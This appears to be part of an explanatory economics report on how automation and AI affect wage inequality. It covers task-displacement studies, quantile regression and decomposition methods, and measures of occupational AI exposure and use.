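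### Task displacement and American wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, attribute 50 to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to task displacement. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States, and estimated the share of each group's work lost to automation.

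Nobody records the tasks that workers lose to automation, so "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality" infers them from the share of each industry's income that goes to pay, which falls when machines take over work. The paper takes the part of this fall associated with automation and assigns it to the groups of workers that held most of the industry's routine jobs. Suppose automation lowers labour's share of income in car manufacturing by 20%, and a group earns half its pay there and is twice as likely as the average car worker to hold a routine job. The group's task displacement from car manufacturing is then 0.5 × 2 × 20%, or 20%.

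In the simplest comparison, groups with 10 percentage points more displacement had about 16% lower wage growth. The relationship remained when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for the decline of unions, rising market power and investment in equipment that doesn't replace workers. They also used a model to add the reallocation effect, in which displaced workers compete for other groups' tasks, and found that automation could change relative wages substantially while raising productivity only modestly.

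The estimate assumes that the jobs automated within an industry were routine ones, and that no other cause affected the same groups in the same industries. The first assumption is plausible for robots and payroll software but would be a poor guide to AI. The 50 to 70% refers only to differences between groups, and most wage inequality is within groups.

### The objection from occupations

Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013), in *Don't Blame the Robots*, argued that polarisation explains American wages poorly. Schmitt pointed to the timing in a summary of the same title for CEPR, the think tank where he worked. Employment had been growing in high-wage occupations and shrinking in middle-wage ones almost continuously since the 1950s. Because this trend did not change, it cannot easily explain why pay rose quickly for everyone until the 1970s and became much more unequal from the 1980s.

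Wages in the 2000s were a second difficulty. If technology had raised demand for low-paid service work, wages there should have grown faster than in the middle. Low-wage employment did expand, but Mishel noted in the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States* that pay fell among the lowest-paid tenth of workers and did progressively better further up the distribution. Mishel and colleagues also found that a large and growing part of the rise in inequality was among people in the same detailed occupation, which shifts between occupations can't explain. They blamed policy, including the minimum wage and the weakening of unions.

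Autor accepted part of this in a 2014 paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, where he agreed that job polarisation need not bring wage polarisation. Most people can learn to clean or serve food fairly quickly, so workers who lose routine jobs move into this work and hold down its pay, as the middle worker did in the example. The task model is therefore compatible with low-paid jobs growing while their pay falls, but this pattern is evidence against the simple prediction that wages at the bottom must outpace the median.

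Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimate that new tasks for workers almost exactly offset automation between 1947 and 1987, and that afterwards automation sped up while new tasks arrived more slowly. Losing the same old tasks can harm workers more when fewer new ones replace them. This explanation of the timing is plausible but hard to test, because they infer both automation and new tasks from changes in labour's share of income instead of counting them.

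Inequality within occupations is the hardest part of the objection to answer. The task model can produce it if people in the same job are good at different tasks. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, treat jobs as bundles of tasks and find that the effects on earnings vary widely when automation changes the mix. An analyst who is good at modelling but poor with clients loses if AI does the modelling, while a colleague with the opposite strengths gains. But the model's ability to produce such inequality is not evidence that this mechanism caused the American rise.

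### Expert and inexpert tasks

Pay in routine occupations has not consistently fallen even where employment has. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that this is because the effect on pay depends on whether automation removes the harder or the easier tasks in a job. In their account, each worker must do all the tasks in an occupation that machines haven't taken over, so only people who can do the hardest one qualify. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so employment grows and pay falls. If they take over the easy ones, fewer people qualify for what is left, so employment falls and pay rises. These changes in pay and employment are relative to the average occupation.

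Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose work computers could largely take over. Software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them with problems that take training to solve. It took over the more specialised work of stock and inventory clerks, such as pricing and compiling inventories, and left them with counting, weighing and stocking shelves.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
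|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

An index of exposure to automation would have put both occupations in the same category, yet pay rose 39% in one and fell 13% in the other.

To test the idea across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the vocabulary of job descriptions, so that the measure didn't depend on their own judgement. A task counts as more expert if its description uses words that are rare in ordinary English and tend to occur in one field, such as engineering or plumbing. They then compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018, using a language model's numerical representation of each description to decide which tasks had disappeared, survived or been added.

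Relative wages fell and employment rose in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones. The reverse happened in occupations that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks had rising wages and employment, while those that lost tasks had falling employment but not falling wages.

Some of the evidence fits other explanations too. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employers may have cut accounting clerks because each one now did more work and there was only so much accounting to do. An occupation's average wage also depends on who is in it. Through this composition effect, the average falls if less experienced people enter inventory work, even if no existing clerk takes a pay cut. For the overall distribution, the change in the newcomers' pay matters as much as the change in the occupation's average. A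 warehouse job at $12.43 may be a raise for someone who previously earned $10.

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that a single technology can raise the barriers to elite occupations while opening others to more people. AI could do both. A senior lawyer becomes more valuable if AI drafts routine contracts and leaves more time for difficult judgements. If AI makes those judgements instead, more people can do the lawyer's job. The effect on wage inequality depends on which change is more common in well-paid work and which in badly paid work.

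### AI and labour demand inside firms

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, looked for these effects in American firms between 2010 and 2023. They used online CVs to find the employees who build AI applications at each firm, had a language model extract what those applications do, and compared the descriptions with the tasks of each occupation. This method measures the AI that firms have developed themselves but misses the AI they buy.

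Firms mentioned skills less often in job advertisements when the related tasks were more exposed to AI. A rise of one standard deviation in a task's exposure reduced demand for those skills by about 2%, compared with other tasks in the same occupation, firm and year. AI was therefore replacing some human work, and the exposed tasks were more common in occupations around the 90th percentile of pay.

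AI can reduce demand for a task without reducing the number of jobs. Suppose a job has ten equal tasks. Its mean exposure is 10% whether AI does a tenth of the work in every task or all of the work in one. In the second case, the worker can spend the freed time on the nine tasks that AI doesn't do. Hampole and colleagues' model predicts that higher mean exposure lowers employment, but that concentrating the exposure in a few tasks raises it.

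Simply comparing firms that used more AI with firms that used less would be misleading, because large and profitable firms adopt it first. The study instead used the universities from which each firm had historically recruited. If those universities later produced more AI graduates, AI became cheaper for the firm to adopt for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects. With this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's mean exposure reduced its share of a firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the concentration of that exposure raised it by about 7.5%.

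For highly paid occupations, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Within firms, employment in occupations at the 90th percentile of pay fell by about 3.1% relative to those at the bottom. But firms that adopted AI also grew faster, and they employed many people in highly paid jobs. When Hampole and colleagues included this growth, highly paid occupations slightly increased their share of total employment. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, nearly 2% of their employment share. Food preparation also lost share, even though AI could do little of the work, because restaurants and canteens rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

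These results concern employment, which can rise while pay falls, as it did for the inventory clerks. They also mostly predate generative AI, which can do a wider range of cognitive tasks. The results are relevant to wages mainly because high exposure among well-paid workers did not lead to a large fall in demand for them.

### The pattern each account predicts

The accounts differ in where on the wage distribution technology raises pay most. The table shows the effect on percentage wage growth, compared with a world without the technology. The U-shape of routine-biased change is often lopsided. In the three-worker example, the low-skilled worker lost 18%, the middle worker lost 45%, and the high-skilled worker gained. Automation of highly paid tasks can produce the same falling pattern as simplification, so the pattern alone doesn't identify the cause. Augmentation has no row because its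 effect depends on whom it helps and how easily employers can substitute between tasks.

| Account | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90/50 ratio | 50/10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-biased: rises with pay | Smallest gain | Middling gain | Largest gain | Rises | Rises |
| Routine-biased: U-shaped | Better than the median | Smallest gain or largest loss | Better than the median | Rises | Falls |
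| Simplification: falls with pay | Largest gain | Middling gain | Smallest gain, or a loss | Falls | Falls |

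## Quantile regression and what its results mean

The accounts of technology and pay differ in their predictions for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so testing them requires an estimate at each. Most empirical work in economics estimates only averages. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke put the share at 95% in their textbook chapter *Quantile Regression*.

The average effect of AI on wages doesn't show how it changes inequality. If AI adds $20 an hour to the combined pay of the ten workers with wages from $10 to $62, the average effect is $2 however they share the money. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.309 to 0.287 if each worker gets $2, falls to 0.249 if the two lowest-paid workers get $10 each, and rises to 0.351 if the best-paid worker gets all $20. Quantile regression can tell these cases apart because it estimates an effect at each percentile. Its conditional and unconditional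 forms can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a technology widens inequality.

### Conditional quantile regression

Ordinary regression chooses the prediction with the smallest squared errors, which gives the mean. A different penalty for errors gives a percentile. To find the 90th percentile of a set of wages, charge 0.9 for every dollar by which a wage exceeds the guess and 0.1 for every dollar by which a wage falls short of it, then pick the guess with the lowest total cost. Statisticians call this penalty the check function. For a wage that differs from the guess by u, it is

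ρτ(u) = u · (τ − 1[u < 0])

where τ (tau) is the percentile written as a fraction, here 0.9, and 1[u < 0] equals 1 if the wage is below the guess and 0 otherwise.

For the ten wages, a guess of $34 gives a total penalty of 42 and a guess of $40 gives 36. Raising the guess by a dollar reduces the penalty by 0.9 for each wage above it and adds 0.1 for each wage below it. The total therefore falls until nine wages are at or below the guess and one is above, which is where the 90th percentile lies. Any guess between $40 and $62 gives the same total of 36, and by convention the lowest one counts as the percentile. With τ at 0.5, errors in both directions are weighted equally and the best guess is the median.

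Mathematicians had fitted lines by minimising absolute errors since the eighteenth century, according to Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, but he knew of nobody who had tried percentiles other than the median before he and Gilbert Bassett did so in the mid-1970s. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, replaced the single guess with a prediction that depends on each person's characteristics. Applied to AI and wages, it would be

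Qτ(wage) = α(τ) + β(τ)·AI + γ(τ)·X

where AI is 1 for workers who use AI and 0 for others, and X stands for characteristics such as education and occupation. A computer finds the coefficients with the lowest total cost. With τ at 0.9, about 90% of workers then earn less than the equation predicts for them. Repeating the calculation for other values of τ gives a separate AI effect, β(τ), at each percentile.

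If the equation leaves out worker characteristics X, β(0.9) is the 90th percentile of AI users' wages minus the 90th percentile of non-users' wages. When X is included, a worker's percentile is their position among people with the same characteristics, which is why economists call the estimate conditional. Someone at a high conditional percentile may have a modest wage, since the best-paid high-school graduates earn far less than the best-paid degree holders.

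A conditional effect that rises with the percentile therefore means that pay is more unequal among AI users than among similar non-users. Angrist and Pischke write that many labour economists see growing inequality among similar workers as especially strong evidence that the labour market has fundamentally changed, because changes in institutions such as unions can't easily explain it. But inequality can grow among similar workers while shrinking across the whole workforce.

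### A rising effect that narrows the gap

Imagine two identical towns, each with ten clerks and ten lawyers. The clerks earn $10, $11, $12, $13, $14, $15, $16, $17, $18 and $20 an hour. The lawyers earn $25, $28, $30, $32, $35, $38, $42, $50, $60 and $80. One town then gets an AI program that raises the pay of only its four best-paid clerks, by 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%.

| Percentile | Clerks without AI | Clerks with AI | Change | All workers without AI | All workers with AI | Change |
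|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $10 | $10 | 0% | $11 | $11 | 0% |
| 50th | $14 | $14 | 0% | $20 | $24 | 20% |
| 90th | $18 | $20.70 | 15% | $50 | $50 | 0% |

Among clerks, the effect is zero up to the 60th percentile and then rises steadily, while among lawyers it is zero at every percentile. Conditional quantile regression would correctly show that AI had made pay more unequal among clerks and had not made it more equal among lawyers.

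In the workforce as a whole, the 90/50 ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.1, because the best-paid clerks are in the middle of the town's wage distribution. The 50/10 ratio rises from 1.8 to 2.2, and the 90/10 ratio stays at 4.5. The skill-biased, routine-biased and simplification accounts make predictions about percentiles of the whole workforce, so only the columns on the right can be used to test them. The clerks' results are not evidence that AI raises pay most at the top of the labour market.

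### Unconditional quantile regression

Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2009), in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions*, found a simple way to estimate effects on the percentiles of everyone's pay together. They replace each worker's wage with a number called the recentred influence function, or RIF, and then run an ordinary regression on it. For a worker with wage y, the number is

RIF(y; qτ) = qτ + (τ − 1[y ≤ qτ]) / f(qτ)

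where qτ is the wage at the chosen percentile and f(qτ) is the density of workers at that wage, meaning the share of the workforce in each one-dollar band of pay around it. The fraction measures how much one more worker with wage y would pull the percentile up or down.

Suppose the median wage is $20 and 2% of workers are in each one-dollar band near it. Everyone who earns more than $20 gets a RIF of 20 + 0.5/0.02, or $45, and everyone else gets 20 − 0.5/0.02, or −$5. Half the workers are in each group, so the average RIF is $20, which is the median. The average RIF equals the percentile wage at every percentile, so a regression of the RIF on workers' characteristics splits up that percentile wage in the same way that a regression of wages on those characteristics splits up the mean wage.

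Now suppose a third of the workers use AI, and 30% of the users earn $20 or less, compared with 60% of the non-users. The users' average RIF is $30 and the non-users' is $15, so a regression with no control variables gives AI a coefficient of $15. In general, if F1(qτ) is the share of users who earn qτ or less and F0(qτ) is the same share for non-users, the users' average RIF is qτ + (τ − F1(qτ))/f(qτ) and the non-users' is qτ + (τ − F0(qτ))/f(qτ). Subtracting one from the other gives the coefficient:

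β = (F0(qτ) − F1(qτ)) / f(qτ)

With the numbers above, this is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.02, again $15. Firpo and colleagues show that this expression gives how fast the percentile moves as the share of AI users grows, so the $15 is not a raise that any worker gets. If the share of AI users rises by one percentage point, and the new users' pay is distributed like that of existing users, then 0.3% of the workforce moves from below $20 to above it. The median must then rise past another 0.3% of workers. With 2% of workers in each one-dollar band, that takes a rise of 15 cents, one hundredth of the coefficient.

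The coefficient is less reliable for large changes. If the remaining two-thirds of workers all became users, multiplying $15 by two-thirds would predict a median of $30. The actual median would be the median among users, which could easily be $26. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2018) give the same warning in *Decomposing Wage Distributions Using Recentered Influence Function Regressions*. This matters for AI because adoption may go from very few workers to most of them within a few years.

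With control variables, the method relies on choosing the right equation for the RIF, which is an abstract quantity. *Unconditional Quantile Partial Effects via Conditional Quantile Regression* (2023) criticises this and instead starts from conditional estimates. For each type of worker, it finds the conditional percentile that corresponds to the wage in question and uses the effect there. In the two towns, a wage of $20 is at the top of the clerks' distribution and below every lawyer's pay, so the effect on the town's median comes from the best-paid clerk. Firpo and colleagues had already shown that an unconditional effect is a weighted average of conditional effects matched in this way. The choice of equation made little difference in their data, where a much more flexible one with up to 432 parameters gave very similar results.

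### The case of trade unions

Firpo and colleagues showed the difference using union membership and survey data on 266,956 American men from 1983 to 1985. Ordinary regression gave an average union wage premium of 17.9 log points after controlling for education, experience, race and marital status. These are the estimates at three percentiles, also in log points.

| Percentile | Conditional effect | Unconditional effect |
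|---|---|---|
| 10th | 28.8 | 19.5 |
| 50th | 19.5 | 33.7 |
| 90th | 8.8 | −13.5 |

In the conditional estimates, union members earned more than similar non-members at all three percentiles, and the premium was largest at the bottom. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 20 log points narrower among members than among similar non-union men.

The unconditional estimates describe the pay distribution of all men. If the share of men in unions rose by 10 percentage points, the 10th percentile would rise by about 2.0 log points and the median by 3.4, and the 90th would fall by 1.4. The 90/10 gap would narrow by 3.3 log points, but the 50/10 gap would widen by 1.4. This widening can't be inferred from the conditional estimates, which fall steadily from the bottom of the distribution to the top. The unconditional effect peaks at about 40 log points near the 35th percentile and is negative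 above the 80th.

Firpo and colleagues explain the pattern by two effects of unions, which make pay more equal among members and raise members' pay above that of similar non-members. Both effects raise low wages. At the top of the wage distribution, the first holds down skilled members' pay while the second raises it.

The unconditional estimate is a weighted average of conditional effects, but it can be negative even when all the conditional effects in the table are positive. This is because the table comes from an equation that assumes the same union effect for every type of worker at a given percentile. When Firpo and colleagues let the effect vary, it was often negative for men with a lot of education and experience. These men are concentrated at the top of the overall distribution, so the unconditional estimate there mostly reflects the effect on them.

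The choice of method also changes the explanation of past changes in inequality. Union membership fell for decades. The unconditional estimates imply that this decline narrowed inequality in the lower part of the distribution and widened it at the top, which is roughly what happened. The conditional estimates imply a steady widening throughout the distribution.

### Percentiles and the people at them

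Koenker uses the term "quantile treatment effect" for the gap between a given percentile with a treatment and the same percentile without it. In the two towns, AI's effect at the median of all workers is $4. This is the difference between the medians of two distributions, and it need not describe what happened to any individual.

In the ten-wage economy, suppose AI cuts the pay of the worker earning $40 to $28 and raises the pay of the worker earning $28 to $44. The sorted wages are the same as before except that the ninth is now $44. The 90th percentile has risen by 10%, although the worker who used to be there has lost 30%.

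A change at a wage percentile can be read as the effect on the workers who were at that percentile only under rank invariance, the assumption that each worker would have the same pay rank with or without the treatment. Wage data can't confirm this directly because no one observes the same worker in both situations. Some methods need only a weaker assumption, rank similarity, which lets workers change ranks as long as the treatment doesn't move them systematically. Koenker's example of a violation is a medicine that makes the frailest patients the most robust and vice versa.

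AI could plausibly violate both assumptions. For example, if it helps weak writers enough, some of them may overtake stronger ones. This does not affect conclusions about inequality, since the 90/10 ratio depends only on the wages at the two percentiles, not on who earns them. It does affect any claim that AI has raised or lowered the pay of particular high earners. Testing such a claim requires data that follow the same workers over time.

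### Counterfactual distributions

Another approach estimates what the entire wage distribution would have been if one factor had not changed. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) did this in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992* by giving some workers in the data more weight than others.

Their simplest example concerns American men with 12 years of schooling and 10 to 30 years of experience. In 1979, 47% of them were in unions, and in 1988, 35% were. To estimate what the 1988 wage distribution would have been without this decline, they count each union member in the 1988 data as 0.47/0.35, or 1.34 workers, and each non-member as 0.53/0.65, or 0.82 workers. This raises the union share to 47% and leaves each worker's 1988 wage unchanged. The difference between the weighted and unweighted distributions is the estimated effect of the decline in unions.

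With many characteristics, there are too many combinations to count separately, so DiNardo and colleagues estimated the probability that a worker with given characteristics came from the 1979 data rather than the 1988 data. They gave more weight to types of workers that were more common in 1979. For the minimum wage, they instead replaced the part of the 1988 distribution below the 1979 minimum with the corresponding part from 1979. The table shows their results for men between 1979 and 1988, in log points. The columns may not add up because of rounding.

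| | 90/10 gap | 90/50 gap | 50/10 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | +19.5 | +11.9 | +7.6 |
| Lower minimum wage | +4.9 | 0.0 | +5.0 |
| Fewer union members | +2.1 | +4.0 | −1.9 |
| Other characteristics of workers | +4.0 | +0.3 | +3.8 |
| Supply and demand | +4.0 | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| Unexplained | +4.4 | +4.5 | −0.1 |

The falling minimum wage accounts for two-thirds of the widening in the lower half of the wage distribution and none in the upper half. This supports both Card and DiNardo's emphasis on the minimum wage and Autor, Katz and Kearney's reply that it can't explain the widening at the top. Among women, the 90/10 gap rose by 32.8 log points, and the minimum wage accounts for 45% of that rise.

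DiNardo and colleagues put skill-biased technology in the last row, with everything else they could not measure, so the 4.4 log points in that row are not an estimate of technology's effect. A study that attributed the unexplained remainder after 2022 to AI would have the same weakness. The results also depend on the order in which the factors enter the calculation, but the minimum wage and unions remained important when they repeated it in reverse order.

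Reweighting can also remove some composition effects. Weighting this year's workers to match last year's mix of ages, education and occupations removes the part of the change in wages that comes from shifts in that mix. It can't remove the part that comes from shifts in characteristics missing from the data.

### Splitting up the change at one percentile

The 2018 paper by Firpo and colleagues combines reweighting with RIF regression to explain why a particular percentile changed. Let Q0 and Q1 be the 90th-percentile wage in an earlier and a later year. Let QC be what the 90th percentile would have been if the later year's workers had earned what the earlier year paid people with their characteristics. Then

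Q1 − Q0 = (Q1 − QC) + (QC − Q0)

The first bracket is the wage structure effect, the change in pay for people with given characteristics, and the second is the composition effect. If the 90th percentile rises by 12 log points and QC is 5 log points above Q0, composition accounts for 5 log points of the rise and the wage structure for 7. Those 7 include any effect of AI on the pay of given workers, along with the effects of everything else that changed pay in those years.

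RIF regressions then divide each part among the characteristics. In the data on men from 1983 to 1985, the college coefficient, which compares graduates with men who had only finished high school, was 58.2 log points at the 90th percentile and 19.6 at the 10th. If another 10% of all men were college graduates instead of high-school graduates, the 90th percentile would rise by about 5.8 log points and the 10th by 2.0. The 90/10 gap would grow by nearly 4 log points even if neither group's pay changed.

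The method extends a decomposition for averages named after Evelyn Kitagawa, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder. Flachaire and Picard (2025) note in *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning* that this decomposition is widely used. One weakness of the method is that RIF regression only approximates the composition effect, so Firpo and colleagues recommend always reporting the gap between its estimate and the one from reweighting.

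The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the share of the wage structure effect attributed to a factor depends partly on an arbitrary choice of reference group. Suppose graduates are 40% of workers and their pay rises by 10 log points relative to everyone else's. If non-graduates are the reference group, education contributes 4 log points to the change in average pay. If graduates are the reference group, it contributes minus 6, and the unexplained part is 10 log points larger.

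Firpo and colleagues applied the method to American men's wages between the late 1980s and the mid-2010s, when inequality rose at the top and fell at the bottom. No single factor explained both changes. The rising return to education, especially beyond high school, contributed most to the rise in inequality at the top. Changes linked to occupations pushed wages towards polarisation, but changes linked to industries mostly offset this effect in the upper part of the distribution. This may be why other researchers found the effect of routine-biased change easier to see in employment than in wages.

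### When a result is causal

Each of these methods describes wages correctly under fairly weak conditions. Calling the result an effect of AI requires more.

Conditional quantile regression requires that, among workers with the same recorded characteristics, those who use AI would otherwise have earned the same as those who don't. The pencil problem therefore arises at every percentile. Suppose AI has no effect on pay and an employer gives it to the five best-paid of the ten clerks. The median user earns $17 and the median non-user $12, a false premium of 42%. The premium is 50% when the lowest-paid user is compared with the lowest-paid non-user, and 43% when the highest-paid are compared. AI would wrongly appear to raise pay throughout the distribution, and slightly more at the bottom.

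Following the same people over time removes lasting differences between them, but it can change what a percentile means. One common model gives each worker a personal constant that is the same at every percentile. Koenker, who proposed an early version, now calls it rather naive. In such a model, a worker at the 90th percentile is earning a lot by their own standards. A nurse and a banker can both be there in a good year, so a larger effect at higher percentiles does not imply a higher 90/10 ratio.

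An unconditional estimate must meet a further condition to predict the effect of spreading AI to more workers. Kaplan (2020), in *Interpreting Unconditional Quantile Regression with Conditional Independence*, shows that the change in who gets the treatment must be unrelated to what people would earn with and without it, given the control variables. In the union example, a ban on unions would meet this condition because it applies to everyone, but a campaign telling workers that unions help the less skilled most would not, because it would attract those with the most to gain. Similarly, the estimate could predict the effect of giving AI licences to randomly chosen analysts, but generally not of giving them to the analysts who would benefit most.

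Reweighting and decomposition assume ignorability and overlap. Ignorability means that workers with the same recorded characteristics are also alike in unrecorded ways across the two groups or years. Overlap means that the groups contain comparable workers, so estimating what AI users would earn without AI requires some non-users of every type. If all programmers used AI, the data would include no programmers without it to compare them with.

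Researchers who doubt these assumptions can look for an instrument, something that changes who uses AI but affects pay in no other way. Hampole and colleagues used the universities from which firms recruited as an instrument in their study of employment. Suppose a firm offers AI to half its staff by lottery, 70% of those with an offer use it, and 10% of the others find it for themselves. If the offer discourages nobody, 60% of staff would use AI only if offered it. Abadie, Angrist and Imbens showed in 2002 how to estimate quantile effects for this group, even though nobody can say exactly who belongs to it. The results apply only to this group, and the 90th percentile of its pay may be far from the country's.

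Chernozhukov and Hansen's method also uses instruments and estimates effects on everyone, but it requires rank similarity. *Identification and Estimation of Unconditional Policy Effects of an Endogenous Binary Treatment* (2020) shows that effects on the wage percentiles of the whole workforce depend on which instrument changes. For example, a subsidy for AI and a training course may lead different people to use AI, and so have different effects on the same percentile.

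None of these methods measures how AI changes the pay of people who don't use it. DiNardo and colleagues say that little can be done about the same problem with unions, and they assume that union and non-union pay don't change when membership does. In the three-worker example, automation cut the bookkeeper's pay by 45% and the cleaner's by 18%, so a study that used the cleaner as the unaffected comparison would put the bookkeeper's loss at only 33%.

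## Measuring exposure to AI and use of AI

To estimate AI's effect on wages, researchers need to know which workers it affects. Some measure how exposed each occupation is, while others measure use by surveying workers and firms or by analysing conversations with chatbots. Exposure scores cover nearly every occupation, including those where AI is still rare, but they show only where AI could affect work. Data on use show how people actually use AI, but people who choose to use it differ from those who don't.

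### Abilities and patents

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, built a standard index from the abilities that jobs require. They took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and strategy games, and 52 human abilities, such as deductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. People recruited online judged how closely each application was related to each ability, which gave a score between 0 and 1. The sum of an ability's ten scores is its exposure, A. The Occupational Information Network, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, rates how important each ability is in an occupation (I) and how much of it the work involves (L). An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

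exposure = Σ(A · L · I) / Σ(L · I)

The division matters for surgeons, who need steady hands and dexterity as well as reasoning. The sum on the top line ranks them third among all occupations, but dividing by the bottom line drops them to 387th, about the middle. Physicists fall only from fourth to 61st. For example, suppose reasoning has an exposure of 6 and steadiness an exposure of 2, and each ability a job needs gets a weight of 1. A surgeon who needs both has a sum of 8 and an average of 4, while a physicist who needs only reasoning has a sum and an average of 6. Meat slaughterers need manual abilities similar to a surgeon's but much less reasoning, and they are at the 2nd percentile of exposure.

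After ChatGPT appeared, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, recalculated the index using language modelling alone. The scores hardly changed (the correlation with the old ones was 0.979), but telemarketers moved to the top. Their score would be the same whether AI suggested replies during a call or made the call itself, because the index is designed not to distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

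Michael Webb's 2020 index measures the overlap between the text of AI patents and descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. An occupation scores highly if inventors have patented AI that does what its workers do. Webb treats this overlap as potential for automation, but a patent doesn't show whether employers will use the invention instead of a worker or alongside one. The index also ranks jobs differently from most other exposure measures. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares six measures, calls Webb's results anomalous because physical jobs score highly.

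### Rating tasks

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rates tasks instead of abilities. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and GPT-4. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. A task is in category E1 if a chatbot alone could do this, E2 if it would take additional software built on the model, and E0 if neither would be enough.

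An occupation then gets three scores. α is the share of its tasks in E1, ζ is the share in E1 or E2, and β counts each E2 task as half. If two of a job's ten equally weighted tasks are in E1 and four are in E2, α is 20%, β is 40% and ζ is 60%. Estimates of exposure depend heavily on the choice of score. Based on the human ratings, 3% of American workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but up to 49% did when additional software and other kinds of generative AI were included.

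Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven newer models rate the Labor Department's tasks against the abilities of current AI systems. The biggest difference from the 2023 scores was in how much credit to give tasks that need software nobody has built yet. Their preferred index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores if these tasks get half credit, but more if they get none. Data can't determine the right amount of credit, because it depends on how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today.

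The ratings are also uncertain. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 scores was 0.59 for β and 0.22 for α. Measures may disagree most about the most exposed jobs. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares a rubric with a method based on simulations. Both link moderate or higher exposure to writing, reading and similar skills. For high exposure alone, programming stands out under the rubric, but no single skill does in the simulations.

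### Separating help from replacement

Eloundou and colleagues' scores don't distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them either. In *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an International Monetary Fund paper, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) tried to add this distinction to the Felten index by lowering the exposure scores of occupations in which AI seemed more likely to complement workers than to displace them. They judged this from the Labor Department's information on working conditions, such as responsibility for other people, and on how much preparation a job requires.

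Judges and procurement clerks rank sixth and seventh in the original index. The adjustment for complementarity treats judges as better protected than clerks, because societies are unlikely to let AI sentence people without supervision. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that high earners were more likely to work in jobs with both high exposure and high complementarity, which suggests that AI could help them more than it threatens them.

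The adjustment is a forecast of how employers, customers and the law will treat AI, based on how people work now. Protection from displacement also doesn't guarantee higher pay, because simplifying a job can lower its pay without replacing anyone.

### Records of conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index uses data on what people do with AI to distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them. Anthropic matches conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to tasks in the Labor Department's database. Modifying software accounted for 2.68% of conversations in early 2025. The index counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task or mainly passes results back for the AI to continue, and as augmentation if the user works through a task with the AI, has it check their work or uses it to learn.

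*AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) links these records to American pay data. They call the result exposure, although it measures use. After adjusting for workers' characteristics and the content of their jobs, they found that occupations with more Claude conversations paid slightly more. Wages tended to be lower in occupations with more automation and higher in those with more augmentation. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns describe these links as effects of AI, but a comparison of occupations at a single point in time can't show that. Low-paid office jobs may have had more tasks that were easy to hand over to AI.

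The automation label also describes a conversation, not its effect on the job. An analyst who has Claude write a whole report has automated a task, and might then lose work, take on more clients or finish early.

Anthropic's records don't show who the users are. About 20% of conversations matched tasks done by university teachers, but many of these may have come from students. The records also don't cover other companies' products, including the specialised software that many lawyers use.

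Anthropic's newer usage score can't serve as an independent test of the index by Eloundou and colleagues. Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task scores above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in the data and Eloundou and colleagues gave it a β of at least 0.5. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match scored above zero. When they adjusted their own index to fit Claude use, exposure moved towards better-paid occupations, so relying on one company's users can change how steeply exposure appears to rise with pay.

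### Surveys of workers and firms

Surveys can cover users of any AI product as well as people who use none. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which covered 36,644 workers in 35 countries, interviewed face to face, mostly in the first half of that year. Interviewers asked whether they used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT and similar programs as examples. Overall, 12% said yes, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

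Asking workers whether they have used AI doesn't distinguish someone who tried ChatGPT twice from someone who uses it all day, and it misses AI that runs unnoticed inside other software. The answers also depend heavily on the question's wording. In a 2024–25 telephone survey, 30% of workers in the European Union said they had used "AI-powered tools" for work at least once in the past year.

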